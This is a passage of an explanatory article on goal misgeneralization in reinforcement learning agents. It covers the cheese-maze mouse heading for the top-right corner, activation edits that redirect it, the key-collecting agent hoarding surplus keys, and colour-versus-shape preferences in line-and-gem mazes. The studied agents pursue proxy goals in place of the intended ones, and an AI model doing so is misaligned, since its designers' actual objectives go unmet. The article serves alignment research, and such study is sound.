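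Misjudging paths explains less well why the distance between the cheese and the corner matters, since neither path from the decision square runs from one to the other. Poor recognition is a better explanation. All the cheese in training was near the top right, so the network might detect cheese less reliably elsewhere. The agent's general tendency to head for the top right shows that the network's later layers can treat positions differently, though one commenter found the distance effect surprising because the convolutional layers apply the same filters to every part of the picture.

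### Other utility functions

Even with fixed values for two places ruled out, another kind of utility function might still explain the agent's behavior. Grietzer and Turner give a possible example. Suppose that on every turn the agent receives more value the closer it is to the top right, plus a constant amount if it is on the same square as the cheese. The agent discounts the future, and it doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game.

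For this agent, the cheese is a stop on the way to the corner. When the cheese is near the corner, the mouse loses little by fetching it, because it collects nearly as much value on the detour as it would in the corner. Fetching cheese far from the corner keeps the mouse in a low-value part of the maze for the whole detour. A longer walk to the cheese also means that the mouse reaches the cheese later and gets back later. The function reproduces the two effects that Grietzer and Turner trust most, using one set of values for all mazes.

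They doubted that it would match the data in detail but thought such models deserved "a fair shot". They did not fit it to their runs, which leaves the case for context-dependent goals incomplete, because 82.4% is impressive only if a rival model does worse on the same mazes.

They prefer a "shard-like" description, in terms of context-dependent goals. They argue that a utility function accurate enough to match the agent would need a strange mixture of distances, but that this mixture makes sense as a record of the conditions under which cheese-seeking used to earn reward. Their argument is that the shard-like description is shorter and easier to understand, which could be true even if a utility function fits perfectly. The agent's behaviour may also not show how stronger agents would behave, and one commenter predicted that better-trained agents would look increasingly like plain cheese-finders.

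### Would the mouse change its mind?

Dynamic inconsistency would be harder to explain with a utility function. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if its priorities change as it moves through a maze, even though it has learned nothing new and the maze has not changed.

The fixed-value agent can't behave this way. On the approach to the decision square, each step brings the cheese and the corner one step closer, so whichever is worth more remains so. After the agent turns towards the cheese, each step brings the cheese closer and takes the corner further away, which gives the agent more reason to continue. In maze A, the cheese is worth 3.49 and the corner 2.75 at the decision square. Three steps down the corridor, the cheese is worth 4.78 and the corner 2.00.

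An inconsistent mouse might turn into the corridor, walk three squares, head back out, and turn in again when it reached the junction. A single reversal would be weak evidence of inconsistency, because the agent picks its moves partly at random. Stronger evidence would be a stretch of corridor where the most probable move is inwards near the entrance but back out further along, with nothing of value where the two meet. The opposite pattern, where the mouse goes to the cheese from nearby squares and to the corner from squares further off, is consistent with a single utility function, because a discounting agent would do the same.

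Other odd behaviour may only look inconsistent. In one maze from the first write-up, the mouse gets within three squares of the cheese and then goes to the top-right corner. A mouse whose goal was the corner all along might take the same route, so the route doesn't show that the mouse changed its goal.

Grietzer and Turner only "weakly suspect" that the agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its priorities change as it moves through the maze. They explain in a footnote that their statistics could not reveal this, because the regressions cover one choice per maze, at the decision square, and a change of priorities can show up only when choices at different squares are compared. That comparison requires maps of the agent's move probabilities at every square of a maze. Mini and colleagues published some of these maps, but they chose the mazes for being interesting and did not count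 how often the moves conflict. Someone could count the conflicts over a few thousand random mazes without any new training.

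## What do the maze agent's internal activations show?

Counting which way the mouse turns doesn't show how the network chooses a turn. It might represent a target location and work out a route, or it might link features of the picture directly to moves. Two studies from 2023 examined the internal activations of the size-5 network. One found a marker for the cheese's location about halfway through the network, and the researchers could move that marker. The other found signals for single moves, such as "go up", close to the output.

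### Channels and edits

The network passes each picture through 15 convolutional layers, and a few more layers turn the result into a move. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a number, called an activation, at each position. The grid of activations from one filter is called a channel. A filter does the same calculation at every position, so a channel that responds to cheese has high values wherever the cheese is.

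Mini and colleagues edited the network at a layer with 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. At every move, they ran the network on a picture of the maze up to this layer, overwrote some of the activations and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. They left the trained weights unchanged, so any change in behaviour came from the overwritten activations.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

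Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team inspected the other channels by eye and found ten more that tracked the cheese's location.

A channel can track the cheese's location without affecting the mouse's moves. To test whether the eleven channels affect them, the researchers replaced the activations of all eleven with those from a different maze. If the channels affect moves only by encoding the cheese's location, the swap should do nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable move at the decision square 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place and 40% of the time when it was not. Even if the channels encoded the location perfectly, the second figure would not be 100%, because the mouse may make the same move for both locations or ignore cheese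 at the new one.

A second measure gave a less clear result. Across the open squares of 30 mazes, the swap changed the move probabilities by an average of 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with the cheese in a random place. Swapping eleven other channels changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%. The cheese channels therefore seem to carry information besides the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the moves, which would magnify small differences.

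The team then tried to steer the mouse to locations they chose by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They also removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each square of a maze in turn. For each target, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route from the start. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

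These figures are probabilities per move, not success rates. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. The only available success rates are rough estimates from a team member in the discussion under Mini and colleagues' first write-up. The team member estimated that redirection worked about 50% of the time for the top-left corner of the largest mazes and 14% for the bottom-right corner, but added that no one had run the statistics.

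Editing the activations to redirect the mouse works best when the target is near the path from the start to the top-right corner. It gets less reliable the further the target is from that path, and in larger mazes. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. The edits still made distant squares more likely destinations, but real cheese on the same square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese.

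### A target, or a record of where the cheese is?

One reader of the first write-up asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. The team replied that any motivation must be built from simple parts like this one. They also argued that the channels are not interchangeable. For example, an edit to channel 42 seemed to attract the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, so each channel might contribute to a slightly different tendency to pursue cheese.

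The results mostly suggest that these activations represent where the cheese is, rather than how much the mouse wants it. Writing a false location into channel 55 affects the mouse much as placing cheese there would, and it tends to fail where real cheese also fails. A second experiment fits this interpretation. The researchers recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it at every move made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, often as if the cheese were hidden, but adding it made no difference. If the vector controlled how much the mouse wanted cheese, adding it should have increased cheese-seeking. The result better fits a vector that marks cheese as present, since the network can already detect the cheese and adding the vector should do little.

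Overwriting one activation changes a whole series of moves, and the mouse follows corridors to the new location. If it followed a simple rule such as "step towards yellow", it would get stuck against walls. The later layers must therefore combine a location with the layout of the maze, as an agent with a goal over world states would need to do.

The evidence is thinner for the top-right corner, which is the proxy and so the more interesting case. Mini and colleagues could find and move the represented location of the cheese, the intended goal, but they identified no channels that mark the corner as a target. They constructed a "top-right vector" by extending a maze so that its open squares reached further into the corner, and recording how the activations changed. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

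### The channel for "go up"

Jan Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, started from the other end of the network. Betley drew two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the way to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels that responded differently to them. Channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, stood out. Rotated copies brought the total to eight mazes. The channel's activations summed to 36.7 and 35.3 in the two where the mouse had to go up, and to no more than 10.4 in the other six.

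Betley then collected 1,000 mazes with the cheese in its training region and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. In all of them, the mouse stood at the decision square and the channel's total was above 30.

| Where up led, and what the mouse did | Cheese in training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Up led to the cheese, mouse went up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Up led to the corner, mouse went up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
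| Up led to the cheese, mouse went another way | 0% | 4.4% |
| Up led to the corner, mouse went another way | 0.3% | 0.5% |

When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up 95% of the time, usually moving away from the cheese. Betley interprets this to mean that the final layers treat a high total as a sign that the cheese is up, which was reliable in training. The contrast between the two columns may be exaggerated, because decision squares in the training-like mazes are on average closer to the cheese and the corner, and Betley did not control for this.

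To test whether channel 121 causes the upward moves, Betley set it to zero in 1,000 15-by-15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the edit. It found cheese it had previously missed in 15.7% of mazes and missed cheese it had previously found in 3.5%. (The published percentages add up to only 98, but the difference between gains and losses is far larger than the missing 2 points.) The edit shows that channel 121 pushes the mouse up, but not that it represents the corner, since weakening any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

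Channel 73 did for "right" almost exactly what channel 121 did for "up", and other channels seemed to favour left, down or a pair of directions. Betley proposed that the network contains many such components, each responding to different features of the picture and pushing for a particular move, and that the last layers add up the pushes. Suppose that three components push for up with strengths of 12, 9 and 4, and two push for left with 11 and 8. Up wins by 25 to 19, and the addition itself uses no information about what lies in either direction.

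A commenter pointed out that this is close to shard theory, and Betley agreed. But the same sum could implement a utility function. If each push grew with the discounted value of whatever lay in that direction, adding the pushes would amount to comparing values. Researchers would have to know what sets the strength of each push to decide between these possibilities, and Betley left that open.

Betley's own data suggest looking earlier in the network, because much of the choice between cheese and corner seems to happen before the last convolutional layer. Channel 121 indicated the way to the cheese less often when the cheese was further from the top-right corner, which matches the behavioural statistics. In mazes where channel 121 is high, the final sum has little effect on the choice.

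### One network can contain both

A movable target looks like a represented goal, while a channel that makes the mouse go up looks like part of an observation-triggered rule. The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of one calculation. Any network that steers towards a location has to turn that location into a direction before outputting a move, so we would expect direction channels near the output in a planner as well as in a collection of rules.

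A network that plans can also have channels that hold only its next move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Some of its channels hold whole paths for the boxes and the agent, while others hold only the next move. Editing one group of these next-move channels made the agent take a different move 99.7% of the time. Someone who had found only that group might have concluded that the network followed simple rules instead of planning.

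Channel 121 also depends on more than a preference for going up. In all 2,000 of Betley's mazes with a high total, up led to either the cheese or the corner, and never into a wall or back the way the mouse had come. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) reports a similar result for a maze network from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. In a maze without cheese, the network gave "up" a probability of over 80%. In another maze, where the mouse could go up but had to go left to get closer to the corner, it gave "left" a probability of 96%. These are single examples, but they are evidence against a simple preference for "up".

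The cheese channels are as compatible with learned rules as with a planner. A large set of rules could respond to the cheese's location and the walls around the mouse, and produce sensible routes in most mazes. In the CoinRun agent, by contrast, the late layers seem to hold no information about the coin, so neither rules nor a planner would have the coin's location to use.

### What evidence of comparison would add

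Neither study shows the maze network comparing the outcomes of its options. In their study of a Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them guide its actions. The maze edits come closest to showing the third, since a location represented inside the network guides the agent's moves, but they provide no evidence of the second.

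The Sokoban agent shows evidence of all three. Bush and colleagues could read its planned routes from its activations. In some levels it formed an obvious route, dropped it as unworkable and built a longer one. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting. They also built levels with a short and a long route, then edited the plan to exclude the short one. Edits to the final layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of attempts and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

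Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the one with slightly stronger activations suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both paths stayed active. The network compares routes only in a limited way, because the activations do not encode a path's length. Short paths tend to win because they connect to the target sooner.

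The maze agent has no memory and passes each picture through its layers once, whereas these Sokoban networks are recurrent and repeat their calculation several times per move. This makes an extended search harder for the maze agent, but it does not rule out planning. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a residual network, the same broad type as the maze agent's.

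No one appears to have published a comparable analysis of the maze agent. In recent related work, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded approximate goal locations and multi-step plans from a language model moving through a grid (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). Brown and Young trained hundreds of maze agents but modelled their behaviour, not their activations.

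Experiments have not shown that the maze agent represents two routes at once at the decision square, each with a strength that an experimenter could change without moving the cheese or the corner. If it does, strengthening the cheese route should turn the mouse towards the cheese, and walling off the cheese should weaken that route while the mouse is still at the junction. Mini and colleagues' edits moved or hid a target, but none clearly changed how much the target was worth to the agent.

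## Does collecting surplus keys show that the agent values keys?

In the coin and cheese experiments, the proxy was a direction or a place. Matthew Barnett had proposed a game earlier, in 2019, in which the proxy would be a means of getting the reward. The agent moves through a grid maze containing keys and chests. It picks up keys by stepping on them and can carry any number. Stepping on a chest while carrying a key opens the chest and uses up both. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes have far more chests than keys, so the agent nearly always comes across a chest on its way to the next key. Barnett hoped it would learn to collect as many keys as possible. He would then test it in mazes with many keys and few chests, where that habit earns little.

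Barnett compared this to human appetite. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, and people still crave them now that they are plentiful, sometimes so much that it harms their ability to reproduce. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar comparison with people's concern for food and love. But people also get food in ways that no ancestor could have used, such as ordering it by phone, which suggests that they want the food and do not merely repeat old foraging habits. The game provides no such evidence about the agent, which collects keys in a new maze by stepping on them, the only method it ever practised.

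Barnett also suggested, as controls, hard-coding one agent to collect keys as efficiently as possible and another to open as many chests as possible, then seeing which one the trained agent resembled. Experimenters would also test the trained agent in a much larger maze than any in training, to check that it could still find its way around. These controls could show that the agent was competent and was not pursuing chests, but not why it collected keys, since an agent following a simple rule might behave just like the hard-coded collector. One early commenter doubted that key-collecting would be evidence of an internal search if the policy was very simple. Another asked why that mattered, since the danger comes from skills that carry over to new settings when the objective does not.

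A third commenter expected the result to depend on how much the agent could see. An agent that saw only the five-by-five grid around it would have to explore, and picking up any key it saw would work well in training, because it would usually have used its last key by the time it found another. An agent that saw the whole maze could more easily discover the better policy of going to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which would also do well in the test.

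### What the agent did

Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, another of the Procgen games. Their training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and their test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the player in Heist normally sees the whole maze, and the top right corner of the screen shows the keys it holds. So the agent seems to have had the full view the commenter thought would help.

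In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it tried to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display and kept trying for the rest of the episode, while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible, "while sometimes visiting chests".

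Agents also over-collected keys in a later version of the game, used in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, where training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents trained on randomly sampled levels continued to misgeneralize until about 10% of their training levels had many keys and few chests. Agents trained only on levels with many keys did not score well on levels with few keys. A reader of Barnett's proposal had described a human counterpart, that sunlight was once abundant and people who now lack it make little effort to get it. But the agents' low scores might reflect a lack of skill, since they had never practised on levels with few keys.

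### Several reasons to pick up a key

An agent might pick up surplus keys because it values keys for themselves, which could mean that it values holding them or picking them up. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that valued only holding keys would avoid chests and get no reward in training. If the trained agent values keys, it more plausibly values picking them up, and also values chests to some extent.

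The agent might also value keys only as a means of opening chests, but misjudge how many it needs. In training there was a chest for every key, so an agent that estimated its future reward by counting keys would have been about right. In the test there are more keys than chests, so the same estimate is too high. Such an agent has the intended goal and a false belief about how to achieve it. An experimenter could look for this by removing all the chests. If the agent collected keys only to open chests, and could see that there were none, it should stop collecting keys. This experiment would be imperfect, because the training mazes had more chests than keys and a maze without any chests would be unfamiliar.

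A commenter on an early write-up of the experiment suggested a different description: "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". An agent that followed this fixed order would do well in training, where it would reach the chests only a little later. It would not make a special trip to a chest while any key remained. Langosco and colleagues' phrase "sometimes visiting chests" could still fit this description, because an agent walking to a key can open a chest in its path. Counting the trips to chests that were not on the way to a key would settle this. The commenter also asked whether the agent goes on to open all the chests when the inventory display does not distract it. Langosco and colleagues do not report how often it does.

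Finally, the agent may follow an observation-triggered rule, such as approaching anything that looks like a key.

### The keys in the inventory display

The agent's pursuit of the keys displayed in its own inventory is best explained by a network that moves towards key-shaped patches of the picture. The agent has already collected these keys, so it would gain nothing by reaching them if it valued holding keys, picking them up or using them.

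But an agent that valued keys could also make this mistake if it took the display for more keys in the maze. The agent's persistence does not help settle the question, because without memory it cannot discover that it is failing.

The error still suggests that the network did not fully separate "a key that I have" from "a key that I could get", a distinction that any plan for acquiring keys would need. In training, the agent had to use the display, because only the display showed whether it could open a chest. It also had a reason not to chase the display, since doing so would have reduced its reward. Whatever it learned worked well enough for displays of the usual size, but sometimes failed when the agent held an unusually large number of keys.

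We can't be sure that the display caused the behaviour. One of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, trained to reach a yellow line, also occasionally got stuck in corners, although its maze had no inventory display. A simple control would be to move the display to another corner, or to replace the pictures of keys with a number. If the agent followed the pictures, they would be the cause.

The display can't be the whole explanation for surplus collecting, though. The agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also collected surplus keys, and they received grids of ones and zeros instead of a picture. One grid marked the keys still in the maze and another recorded the keys the agent held, so the two never looked alike in the input.

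### A worked example

Collecting surplus keys reveals little by itself about whether an agent values keys, as a small maze shows. The agent starts on square 0 of a corridor whose squares are numbered 0 to 8 from left to right. There are keys on squares 2 and 4 and chests on squares 6 and 8. Two dead-end branches leave the corridor at square 4. The upper one has a key three squares along it, and the lower one has a key five squares along it. The agent can see the whole maze, and the episode ends once both chests are open.

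Each chest is worth 1, multiplied by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a chest opened on step s contributes 0.999^(s − 1) to the return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calculates returns the same way.

A chest-maximiser walks straight along the corridor. It picks up two keys on the way and opens the chests on steps 6 and 8, so its return is

0.999^5 + 0.999^7 = 0.995 + 0.993 = 1.988.

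A key-maximiser values each key that it picks up. Suppose that it also gives a tiny value to chests, so that it has some reason to open them when the keys run out. It takes the corridor keys on steps 2 and 4, the upper key on step 7 and the lower key on step 15. Then it returns to the corridor and opens the chests on steps 22 and 24, for a return of

0.999^21 + 0.999^23 = 0.979 + 0.977 = 1.956.

A third agent follows a rule that sends it to the nearest visible key, or to the nearest chest if no key is visible. "Nearest" means nearest on the screen. At square 4 the upper key is three squares away and the lower key is five, so the agent goes up first, then down, and then to the chests. It takes the same path as the key-maximiser.

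Another simple rule produces the same path as the chest-maximiser's: go to the nearest chest if you hold a key, and otherwise to the nearest key. This is roughly the policy the third commenter had in mind. In this maze, an agent following it takes the key on square 2, heads for the first chest, collects the key on square 4 on the way, and opens both chests on time. So ignoring the surplus keys would not have shown that the trained agent had the goal of opening chests.

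An experimenter could distinguish the key-maximiser from the nearest-key rule by putting a wall in the upper branch, just below the key, so that the key remained visible but out of reach. The key-maximiser would skip that key, take the lower one on step 9, and open the chests on steps 16 and 18. An agent following the nearest-key rule would go up the branch to the wall and stay there until time ran out.

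| Agent | Open maze | Return | Upper key walled off | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-maximiser | 2 keys, both chests by step 8 | 1.988 | Same path | 1.988 |
| Rule: nearest chest if holding a key, otherwise nearest key | Same path as chest-maximiser | 1.988 | Same path | 1.988 |
| Key-maximiser | 4 keys, both chests by step 24 | 1.956 | 3 keys, both chests by step 18 | 1.968 |
| Rule: nearest visible key, otherwise nearest chest | Same path as key-maximiser | 1.956 | Stuck at the wall, no chests | 0 |

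The walled-off key resembles the inventory display, but it is a key that the agent does not have, so an agent that goes after it has not mistaken something else for a key. The agent may still have misread the walls. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports that Heist generates its mazes with the same algorithm as the cheese mazes, which leaves no part of the maze cut off. The agent in the original experiment had therefore probably never seen a key that it could not reach. In the later version of the game, walls are placed at random and some keys are unreachable, so the agents there could have learned a better rule, to go to the nearest key that they can reach.

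The order in which an agent collects keys could show whether it follows this better rule. Suppose the agent starts in a corridor with keys 1 and 5 squares to its right and 2 and 10 squares to its left, and chests beyond the last key on the left. An agent following the rule takes the first key on the right and then turns left, because the next key is three squares away in that direction and four squares away to the right. It later has to come back for the other key on the right, and needs 26 steps to collect all four. A key-maximiser would collect both keys on the right first and need only 20. But the discounted value of the keys differs by only about 0.1% between the two orders, so a trained network that did value keys might easily take the worse one. The experimenter would need many such corridors, with larger differences in length between the two routes.

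### What the experiment did not measure

The returns in the open maze differ by only 1.6%, although the key-maximiser takes three times as many steps. Langosco and colleagues are right that collecting surplus keys lowers the discounted return, but with their discount factor of 0.999 the loss is small unless the agent runs out of time or never reaches the chests. An agent that wanted chests and cared little about delay could wander a lot and lose almost no return. That would not explain why it wandered towards keys, so the agent's paths are better evidence of what it values than its returns are.

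For this experiment, however, the only numerical results Langosco and colleagues published are in a graph of average return during training. The return was much lower on the test mazes than on the training mazes. Part of the gap might have nothing to do with surplus keys, since chests are sparser in the test mazes and even a perfect agent might take longer to reach them. They give the ratio of keys to chests but not the number of each, so the best possible score in each kind of maze is unknown. They describe the surplus collecting and the inventory error but don't say how often either happened. They also report no comparison with Barnett's two hard-coded agents, although for CoinRun they had calculated how an agent that could not see the coin would do.

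Anyone counting surplus keys would also need to allow for the layout. An agent that wants only chests may sensibly pick up several keys before it opens its first chest, as the chest-maximiser does above, and it can collect surplus keys on its route without a detour. Only detours to keys it can't use are evidence of a preference for keys.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* fills some of these gaps. For each level, a program checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests to find the highest possible return, which is roughly the benchmark Barnett wanted from his hard-coded chest-opener. The researchers found it difficult to define a proxy goal for this game, so they measured the average number of keys the agent carried. The test levels contain only three chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably over-prioritising keys. That is better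 evidence of over-collecting than a low score, but it doesn't distinguish a key-maximiser from an agent that goes to the nearest visible key, because both take the same path in the open maze and so carry the same number of keys at every step.

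## What decides which feature of the training levels an agent follows?

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a new place in every maze, so only the object's appearance could guide it to the reward. In the test mazes, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line replaced the yellow line. The mouse went to the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. The agent appeared to follow colour and ignore shape.

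### How well could the agent see the line?

The agent in this test can see little of the objects' shapes. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) sampled 100 levels for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found that shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When an object remained, it covered between one and four pixels.

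They consider the original result relatively weak for this reason, but poor visibility probably doesn't explain all of it. If each object vanishes independently, an agent that went to whichever object it could see, and otherwise chose at random, would reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes, well short of 89%.

For a fairer test, Ramanauskas and Şimşek used 5-by-5 mazes, where the objects are much larger in the picture, and drew the objects in pure colours. They also removed dead ends so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

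The researchers recorded which object each agent reached first in 1,000 test mazes. An agent heading for a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference. They measured skill by episode length: trained agents took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. The same training procedure therefore produced some agents that followed shape and others that followed colour in the same test.

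### A preference for one colour channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this difference to the way computers store colour. The agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line appears in two of the channels, and the agent can learn to find it through either one. On a black background, the objects look like this:

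| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, used in training | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the red channel does the same when the line is green. Both agents earn equally high reward in training, and the seed determines which channel an agent learns to use.

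The original background textures are unevenly spread over the three channels, which probably explains why the red and green lines gave different results. The results looked much more alike with plain black backgrounds. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the channel explanation predicts. Differences in the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

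But brightness in the green channel can't fully explain a preference for a green line over a yellow gem, because the two are equally bright in that channel. Something else must contribute, perhaps the line's shape or a learned aversion to red. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned the shape as well as a colour.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries information about the line. They expected no misgeneralization. When they offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers could not explain why. The two objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the agents must have differed in how they used shape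 or in how they reacted to the green in the yellow line.

They also looked for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines appeared in a single channel. The researchers checked 22 measurements for each agent, so a few unique results aren't surprising. Because of such differences, an interpretation of one trained network, such as the size-5 maze agent, may not hold for another trained in exactly the same way.

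### An object in the maze or a feature of the picture?

The agent in the original line-and-gem experiment may have wanted to reach yellow objects, or it may have moved towards yellow pixels. The later study supports the second explanation, because many agents followed a feature that does not match any kind of object a person would pick out. They followed brightness in the green channel, a property of the file format that groups green lines, yellow gems and white lines together and leaves out red lines.

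The channel experiments show how the agent picks out its target, but they do not show whether it represents being at the target as an outcome. Every agent has to detect its target somehow, so one that goes to the wrong object could still have a goal over world states. A colour-blind person who picks unripe fruit by mistake still wants ripe fruit, and other evidence, such as spitting the fruit out, shows this. The maze agents provide no such evidence because the episode ends as soon as they touch either object. An experimenter could obtain some by letting the agent see the object properly only after reaching it, and leaving it free to go on to another.

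Position and layout may affect the choice too. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment where an explicit instruction could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain an agent's choice. They propose that subtle features of the environment determine the goal, as an instruction would, and call this implicit goal conditioning.

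If they are right, the same agent would pursue different things in surroundings that look alike to a person, so neither "the yellow object" nor "the yellow pixels" fully describes its target. That fits context-dependent goals, but it also fits a network with several detectors whose outputs vary with the background, where the strongest output determines what the agent pursues. Researchers could test the proposal by naming the features in advance and changing them by hand, as Grietzer and Turner did with distances in the cheese mazes.

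An agent's choices can be orderly on average even when they look inexplicable one at a time. Brown and Young tested each of their maze agents on every pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, they fitted a single score to each object using some of the pairs, then predicted that the agent would reach the higher-scoring object more often in the remaining pairs. Excluding near-ties, they were correct for 89.73% of those pairs. The scores could reflect how much the agent values each object or how strongly its detectors respond to it.

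### Simplicity and the order of learning

Training may select the simplest goal that works. StefanHex and Julian_R (2022) suggested this in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* after discussing the CoinRun agent. "Go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and both earn full reward in training.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues that training is more likely to find goals that fix fewer of the network's weights. In a space of three weights, a behaviour that fixes one weight occupies a surface, and one that fixes two occupies a line. A training algorithm moving through this space is more likely to run into the surface. A footnote adds that weights encode policies, not goals, so the argument also has to assume that simple goals allow simple policies. That assumption is doubtful for the agents here. "Reach the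 coin" is a short description, but a network needs a coin detector to act on it, whereas a preference for moving right needs no detector for the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues similarly expect proxies to use features that are simpler or that the network is biased towards, or to provide more frequent feedback than the intended objective, as keys do compared with chests. But what counts as simple depends on the network and the image. In mazes where every square is 16 by 16 pixels, Brown and Young found that agents on average preferred shape to colour, although colour might seem simpler because each pixel gives it directly, while shape has to be worked out from several. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things.

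Even in their mazes, agents did not always follow shape more than colour. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. The weakest feature was black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, so black pixels give little information about where the target is. Differences in networks, objects and backgrounds could all contribute to the disagreement with the line-and-gem result, and no single experiment varies all three together.

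A commenter on StefanHex and Julian_R's article suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more than how simple the final solution is. Brown and Young's results bear on this, since they trained many agents in two stages, each with its own target. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, the first stage also held back learning in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

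Brown and Young model this by treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the value of the target until it reaches a fixed level, and each feature receives a share in proportion to how fast the network learns about it. Their fitted model has a level of about 1.4 and learning speeds of 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. A simplified calculation, which starts every value at zero and ignores the influence of one feature on another, goes as follows:

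1. Training on a red diamond gives red 0.8 and diamond 0.6.
2. A red cross is now already worth 0.8, so only 0.6 remains to be learned. Cross gets 0.4 of it and red gets 0.2.
3. The agent ends with red at 1.0 and cross at 0.4. Training on the red cross alone would have given red 0.5 and cross 0.9.

Once the agent can earn the reward by following red, it gains little by learning about crosses. The same could have happened within a single stage of CoinRun training. If the agent learned early to earn the reward by moving right, which nearly always led to the coin, it had little to gain by learning what a coin looks like. Nobody has checked this by following a CoinRun agent through training.

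The order of the two training stages made only a small difference overall, but the earlier stage evidently still mattered. Brown and Young's full model, fitted to 298 agents, correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87.10%, and one that used only the last stage was right in 77.28%. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their results could include the kind of variation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

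### Two per cent of the coins

Changing the training levels is a more direct way to change which feature an agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different proportions of randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it, and higher proportions reduced this further. Unlike the training of the ACE agent, this required no human judgement about which reward was correct.

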